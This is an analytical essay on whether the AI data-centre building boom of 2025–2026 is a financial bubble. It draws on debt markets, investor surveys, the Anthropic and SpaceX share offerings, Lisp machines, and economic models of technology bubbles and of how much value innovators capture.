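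Lenders charge weaker companies more for this risk. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out, paid 9.25 per cent on bonds it sold in May 2025. It has no large older business to pay the interest if its customers leave. Oracle has such a business, but it also has more debt and a lower credit rating than the other big hyperscalers. By December 2025, insuring Oracle's bonds against default for five years cost more than 1.2 per cent of their value a year, over twice as much as that summer. The BIS, an international organisation of central banks, found that the price of such insurance had risen most for hyperscalers with lower ratings. It attributed the rise to the amount they were borrowing and to doubts about whether the projects would be profitable.

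Shareholders have been less consistent about Oracle. 赵 reports in *AI投资进入“分歧时代”！这是华尔街最纠结的六个问题* that a Barclays analyst complained in August 2026 that investors had punished the company for spending too much and then for growing too slowly. Oracle started late in cloud computing and had to spend heavily to catch up. That spending may prove to be a good choice if new sites and grid connections become harder to get.

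Bondholders can lose money even if AI does well. The Hyperion debt matures in 2049, by which time Meta will probably have replaced the chips several times. PREA Quarterly (2026), a property investors' magazine, warns that some chips lose their value before their leases end. It also notes that large bond sales like Hyperion's have pushed back the due dates of many data-centre loans, making a sudden refinancing crisis less likely.

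### The case for building

The companies have good reason to build before they know exactly what the computers will do. A data centre full of AI chips can run a coding agent in the morning, answer consumers' questions in the evening and train a new model overnight. Its owner didn't have to predict in 2023 that programming would bring in more money than marketing text. This flexibility doesn't help if total demand is too low, or if better software lets customers do the same work with far fewer chips.

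So far demand has exceeded supply. 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026) reports that, in Goldman's view, investors now accept that the spending of 2023 to 2025 is earning good returns, in some cases better than expected. Computing prices at the time were also well above the long-run level that Goldman assumes. By Morgan Stanley's estimates, owners can earn about $22.9 billion a year per gigawatt by renting out chips, roughly twice what Goldman's 15 per cent target requires. If prices stayed near that level, the companies would reach the target easily. But the fibre companies also saw strong demand at first, and prices fell when everybody's cables were ready.

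Building too little also costs money, as Anthropic's expensive short-term computing contracts show. A cloud company that runs out of computers may lose a customer for years. Suppose an extra block of capacity costs $26 billion a year and earns $40 billion after running costs if customers need it. The owner should build it only if the chance that customers will need it is above 65 per cent. If turning customers away would also lose the owner $20 billion of future profit, that threshold falls to about 43 per cent. Each company may therefore be right to build more than it expects to need, even if all of them together build too much.

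Slow construction may protect the owners from some of that excess. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that shortages of electricity, chips and other equipment could stop builders from finishing everything they have planned. This would hurt lenders to unfinished projects but make working data centres more valuable.

Even Cummings, a pessimist, told Peck that AI would probably make trillions of dollars in profits eventually, but not as soon as the current spending requires.

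### How investors judge it in late 2026

Professional investors have become more doubtful about AI spending. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, a record net 38 per cent thought companies were investing too much in AI (Stringham, 2026, *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*). "Net" means the share who said too much minus the share who said too little. Of the managers surveyed, 52 per cent expected at least one of the largest AI infrastructure companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

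Investors have also started to distinguish between the companies building data centres. The share prices of the large hyperscalers used to move together, but Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that their average correlation has dropped from 80 per cent to 20 per cent since June. Investors have moved away from companies that borrow to build while their profits are under pressure, and towards those that can connect their spending to revenue, such as the largest cloud providers.

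Yet in the same month as the survey, investors bought about $81 billion of new shares in Anthropic, in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares sold at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, though some investors had earlier talked of $2 trillion. The shares rose 17 per cent on their first day, the Associated Press reported. They fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above that price, according to Fortune. SpaceX had gone public in June, and Parekh expects OpenAI to do so in 2027.

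The survey and the share sale are compatible, because a fund manager may think that companies are building too many data centres and still want to own the business that sells the most popular coding agent. But a glut could also hurt Anthropic, which has made huge commitments to buy computing. If prices fell, its rivals could buy at the new price while Anthropic was still paying the old one. The sharp moves in its share price suggest that investors disagree widely about what the company is worth.

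## What larger samples of technologies show

The technologies in the earlier cases all found valuable uses, even where the first investors lost their money. People still write about them because they proved useful, so these cases can't show how often investors in a technology with no clear use make money.

Suppose 100 companies each spend six years on such a technology, and five find a use. A historian who studies only those five will conclude that patience came before every success. But the other 95 were just as patient, so a patient company had a 5 per cent chance of finding a use. Goldfarb and Kirsch make the same point about racehorses in *Bubbles and Crashes*. Even if most winners of the American Triple Crown ate more grain than vegetables, a breeder should find out what the losers ate before changing a horse's diet.

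### Lisp machines and expert systems

In the 1980s, several companies sold computers built specially for AI. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in a language called Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a computer to run it quickly, and members of the group founded Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. to sell such machines. Xerox and Texas Instruments sold their own versions. A machine, usually used by one person, could cost $70,000 or more.

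The main commercial hope was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. One rule might be that if an order includes a second disk drive and the cabinet is full, the customer needs another cabinet. The computer maker DEC used thousands of such rules in XCON, which checked customers' orders for missing parts. Its estimated savings ranged from $25 million to $40 million a year. By 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on in-house AI departments. The American defence research agency, DARPA, also paid for Lisp machines in the laboratories it funded.

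Symbolics sold shares to the public in 1984, and its annual sales passed $100 million about two years later. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics shrank until it filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

Ordinary computers had improved faster than Lisp machines. Suppose a Lisp machine is four times as fast as a workstation and costs four times as much. If workstations double in speed every two years and Lisp machines every three, then after six years the Lisp machine is only twice as fast, for four times the price. Lisp machine makers had built only about 7,000 machines by 1988, so they had few sales to pay for new chips. Nvidia, by contrast, could spread the cost of its chips over millions of game players.

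Expert systems disappointed many buyers too. Specialists found it hard to state everything they knew as rules, and programmers had to keep revising the rules as products changed. Yet an investor in 1985 could have pointed to paying customers and to a program, XCON, that clearly saved money. DEC kept those savings, and XCON ran on DEC's own ordinary computers rather than on Lisp machines.

### Why some technologies produce bubbles

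Goldfarb and Kirsch of the University of Maryland compared technologies that set off a stock-market boom with technologies that didn't. They developed an explanation for the difference using 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, drawn from earlier research on long-term economic change. They then tested it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. Their publisher's figure of 88 technologies combines the two groups.

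They found four factors that make a bubble more likely.

| Factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Nobody knows which companies will profit, or how | In early radio, the money might have been in broadcasting, in radio sets or in transmitters |
| Pure plays | Investors can buy shares in companies devoted to the technology | Internet retailers such as eToys |
| Novice investors | Many buyers have little experience | Newcomers made 40 per cent of venture investments in 2000, up from 10 per cent in the early 1990s |
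| Persuasive stories | A story or event makes many people expect success | Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic preceded 127 share offerings by aviation companies |

On this basis they ranked technologies from 0 to 8, with 8 the most likely to produce a bubble. Radio is one of their clearest booms. Shares in RCA rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. They did not regain their 1929 price until the 1960s, when RCA earned most of its money from television. Television and the telephone had milder booms. Polyester, the laser and insulin had none, although insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children. Goldfarb and Kirsch also discuss technologies that they ranked as likely to produce a bubble but that never did.

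Their best comparison is between electric lighting in Cleveland and in London. Charles Brush lit Cleveland's main square with twelve arc lamps in April 1879, and people were as amazed as they would be in London, where his system set off the British boom of 1882. But Cleveland's wealthy families bought the shares privately and mostly kept them, so others had hardly any market to speculate in. About forty dubious lighting ventures tried to raise money there, apparently without much success. London's stock exchange had low commissions and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay, so people could trade shares they couldn't afford. This suggests that how people can buy shares in a technology affects the chance of a bubble as much as the technology does.

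The explanation is partly circular, because Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices were investing and a recognisable story went with it. A stricter test is whether the four factors predict large rises and falls in price, whether or not they are called bubbles.

The sample only partly corrects for selection bias. It includes technologies that had no bubbles, but nearly all 88 were important enough for historians to list, so it can't show how many promising technologies failed.

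### AI's score of 8

In October 2025 Goldfarb told *Wired* that AI scored 8 out of 8. The score is a warning about share prices, and AI could still be useful. Radio had many listeners while RCA's shareholders were losing 97 per cent of their money.

AI may not have deserved full marks at that time. Most people couldn't buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, which were still private, but they could buy shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The largest builders of data centres were still paying for them mostly from profits, and the executives of Microsoft and Alphabet were not novices.

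More of the conditions were met by the following summer. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and its market value soon passed $2 trillion. *SpaceX's Record IPO Tests the Limits of Narrative Driven Valuation* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) reports that Morningstar, an investment research firm, valued the company's rocket and satellite businesses at about $780 billion. The other $1.2 trillion or so therefore depended on AI. In the first quarter, AI had brought SpaceX $818 million in revenue and an operating loss of $2.47 billion. Much of the hope rested on data centres in orbit, which SpaceX planned to start launching by 2028. Goldfarb expected SpaceX to miss that date and move on to a new story. But he and Kirsch did not call the company a bubble, and advised investors to watch whether the evidence for orbital computing improved.

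The framework is a poor guide to timing. In a 2019 interview for Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, Goldfarb already saw a bubble forming in machine learning, especially in self-driving cars. He was right that many companies in the field were too optimistic. But an investor who avoided everything connected with machine learning from then on would have missed most of Nvidia's growth.

In November 2025, AI was not yet a bubble according to a method by the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, which rates several kinds of stress in the industry as safe, cautious or dangerous (Nolan, 2025). In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) object to giving all of AI one verdict. They argue that the largest suppliers of chips and computing have real revenue and high margins to support their prices, while some private AI laboratories and application companies with thin profits look much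 more like bubbles.

Even a correct warning may not be a reason to sell. Wang and Chen cite research which found that after an industry's shares had risen very quickly, crashes became more likely but average returns were not necessarily lower. For example, if shares are equally likely to fall by 40 per cent or rise by 60 per cent, the average return is 10 per cent despite the high risk of a crash. A crash matters more to investors who have borrowed to invest or will need their money soon than to those who can wait.

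### A boom and bust without foolish investors

Pástor and Veronesi (2009) argue in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that share prices can also rise and fall sharply when everyone is behaving sensibly. In their model, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be, so a few companies try it first. If it works well enough, the rest of the economy adopts it and can't go back.

While only a few companies use a technology, its failure would hurt only them. Investors who own many different shares would hardly notice, so they will accept a modest return. Once the whole economy is about to depend on the technology, bad news about it would hurt almost every company at once. Owning many different shares no longer gives much protection, so investors want a higher return, which means they pay less for the same profits.

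The made-up figures below show how this can produce something that looks like a bubble. They are calculated as if a company paid out the same profit every year forever, which makes its share price the yearly profit divided by the return investors require.

| Stage | Expected yearly profit per share | Return investors require | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies try the technology | 5 | 5% | 100 |
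| It works well, but wide adoption is uncertain | 8 | 5% | 160 |
| Wide adoption is nearly certain | 9 | 9% | 100 |

The news about profits is good throughout, but the price still falls by more than a third in the last stage. Investors who paid 160 could not have predicted this fall, because the technology might never have spread. In the model, they earn a fair return on average across all technologies. The rise and fall appears when researchers look back only at technologies that spread, and this selection can make reasonable investments look like mistakes.

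In the internet boom, Pástor and Veronesi found several of the patterns they expected. One was a rise in beta, which measures how strongly shares move with the rest of the market. The beta of the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and 2002, so by 2002 the index tended to fall 2 per cent when other shares fell 1 per cent. Productivity growth also rose after 2002, by which time they think wide adoption was certain. They found a similar pattern in American railway shares before 1857.

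Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute that the model explains bubbles. Using the original code, they found that under its standard settings prices fall only if the economy has to adopt the technology on one fixed date or never. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, and risk jumps. If companies can adopt at any time, each piece of good news brings the expected date only slightly closer, so risk rises gradually and share prices keep rising with profits.

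Pástor and Veronesi had also run a version with a flexible date and reported a similar pattern, but in the ratio of share prices to the companies' book value. Gutierrez and Ready show that this ratio can fall while prices rise, when book value grows faster than prices.

The two explanations differ most clearly in what happens to expected profits as prices fall. In Pástor and Veronesi's account, prices drop while investors still expect profits to improve. In a mania, investors discover that the profits they expected won't arrive. Gutierrez and Ready found that dot-com companies' profits and profit forecasts fell steeply along with their shares, which fits a mania better. The number of inexperienced buyers is another clue, since it shouldn't matter if everyone is calculating soundly.

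AI companies' share prices and profits were both still rising at the end of 2025, when Gutierrez and Ready's data stop. By 23 November 2026, AI shares had been falling for several weeks, and Krugman (2026) wrote in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* that a bubble was probably bursting, though he was less sure than he had been about American housing in 2005. Nvidia had just reported record profits. Falling prices alongside record profits look a little like Pástor and Veronesi's pattern, but current profits can be high while investors lower their forecasts for later years. A few weeks of prices are also too little evidence, and Anthropic's shares had recovered strongly by early December.

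### How much of the value innovators keep

Investors can be right about a technology and its uses and still receive little of the value. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value created by new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

Nordhaus compared productivity growth with the profits that businesses earned above a normal return on capital. He estimated that companies at first kept about 7 per cent of the gain from an innovation, and that this share shrank by about 20 per cent a year as competitors caught up.

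Suppose an innovation is worth 100 a year to society forever. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, that is worth 100 ÷ 0.09, or about 1,111 today. The innovator earns 7 in the first year and 20 per cent less each year after that. Those earnings are worth 7 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20), or about 24 today, which is 2.2 per cent of the innovation's value to society.

Even with a share this small, an innovation can be a good investment, depending on what it cost to develop. If it cost 10, the innovator more than doubles the money, but if it cost 50, the innovator loses half of it. The estimate is an average for the whole economy, and it includes productivity gains from public research and better education, which no company could have expected to own. The figures also end in 2001, before Google and Facebook became so profitable. An investor can't assume that a particular AI company will keep 2 per cent, but the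 estimate is a good reason to distrust any valuation that starts from AI's total benefit to the economy.

Shipping containers show how this can happen. In 1956 Malcom McLean, a trucking entrepreneur, launched the first container ship. Dockers could move a standard steel box between truck, train and ship without unpacking it, so ships spent less time in port. Colossus, an investment magazine, could find only two people who became rich, or richer, from containerisation itself. One was McLean, who sold his shipping line to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in 1969. The other was the shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig, who invested $8.5 million at $8.50 a share in 1965 and sold at $50 four years later.

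Part of the problem was that the use of a container was obvious from the beginning, so when McLean's ships began to look like a success, every large shipping line could see what to do. The industry spent about $10 billion on container ships between 1967 and 1972, and capacity exceeded demand for years. Price wars followed, and R.J. Reynolds was disappointed with its purchase. Companies that sent their goods by container gained far more. IKEA, whose flat-packed furniture fits well into containers, grew from a regional business into the world's largest furniture retailer. But some customers lost too, since retailers such as Sears and Woolworth couldn't keep up with rivals that made better use of cheap shipping.

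Apple had more time because IBM, DEC and other large computer makers did not take the personal computer seriously at first. Uncertainty about a technology's uses can therefore protect a small company as well as endanger it.

Colossus argues that AI is more like the shipping container, because every large technology company saw its importance at once. In 2025 it advised people who did not already own shares in an AI laboratory not to bother. Those who followed that advice missed a large short-term gain, as investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it went public fourteen months later. Its longer-term forecast could still prove right, since McLean and Ludwig also made their money before the price wars.

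### Do bubbles leave something useful behind?

The economist Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that financial booms are a normal part of technological revolutions. In her account, a revolution begins with a few inventors and adventurous investors. As their successes become known, more investors join in and fund far more companies and infrastructure than the market can yet support. After a crash, governments regulate more firmly and investors become more careful. Businesses then spread the technology through the rest of the economy, often using infrastructure that the boom paid for, until the opportunities run out.

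Perez's theory fits the internet fairly well, but it rests on only five revolutions since the 1770s, and its fit depends heavily on where each one begins and ends. American factories made their largest gains from electric motors in the 1920s, before the crash of 1929, which Perez assigns to a later revolution based on cars and mass production. With boundaries this flexible, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the sequence.

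Perez's sequence is also hard to apply as events unfold. If AI has started a new revolution, the sequence suggests that a crash and then decades of growth may lie ahead. Colossus instead uses her phases to argue that AI belongs to the last stage of the computer revolution, when large established companies capture most new inventions. An investor would act very differently in the two cases.

William Janeway, a venture capitalist who teaches economics at Cambridge, argues more narrowly that a bubble can be productive if it pays for a technology that cautious investors would have left alone. Much depends on what people buy and where the money comes from. A stock-market bubble in railways leaves track behind, and the losses fall mostly on shareholders. A bubble in property funded by banks can damage the whole economy, because failing banks stop lending to everyone else. Bernstein, Kovvali and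 Zhang (2026) similarly distinguish constructive from destructive bubbles in *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive*.

By Janeway's standard, the AI boom has become more dangerous since late 2025, because companies have started to fund more of it with debt. According to Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble*, Janeway has warned that "financial speculation is outpacing productivity gains". DeLong (2025), in *Bubbles Productive and Unproductive*, is more hopeful. He expects the infrastructure and know-how to survive even if many investors lose money.

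However, much of the AI infrastructure won't last as long as a railway. Azhar and his co-author Nathan Warren estimate that about a third of the spending goes to short-lived assets such as chips, according to LIMS's *AI’s double bubble trouble*. Goldman assumes that computing equipment takes about 70 per cent of the money, which would make the problem larger.

American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) rejects the comparison with earlier booms. It argues that there are several bubbles at once, in corporate investment as well as in share prices, and that AI companies have never sold products on the scale needed to make a profit. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 weakens the second claim, although the company made a loss in the next quarter.

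Janeway's argument also needs a comparison with what would have happened without a bubble. As with the leftover fibre, companies might have built some of the useful assets later anyway. The bubble's benefits include only what it made possible sooner and experiments that nobody would otherwise have funded. Some bubbles may even delay a technology. Goldfarb and Kirsch think the London boom set British electric lighting back, and much of the city stayed dark into the 1890s while New York and Paris were lit.
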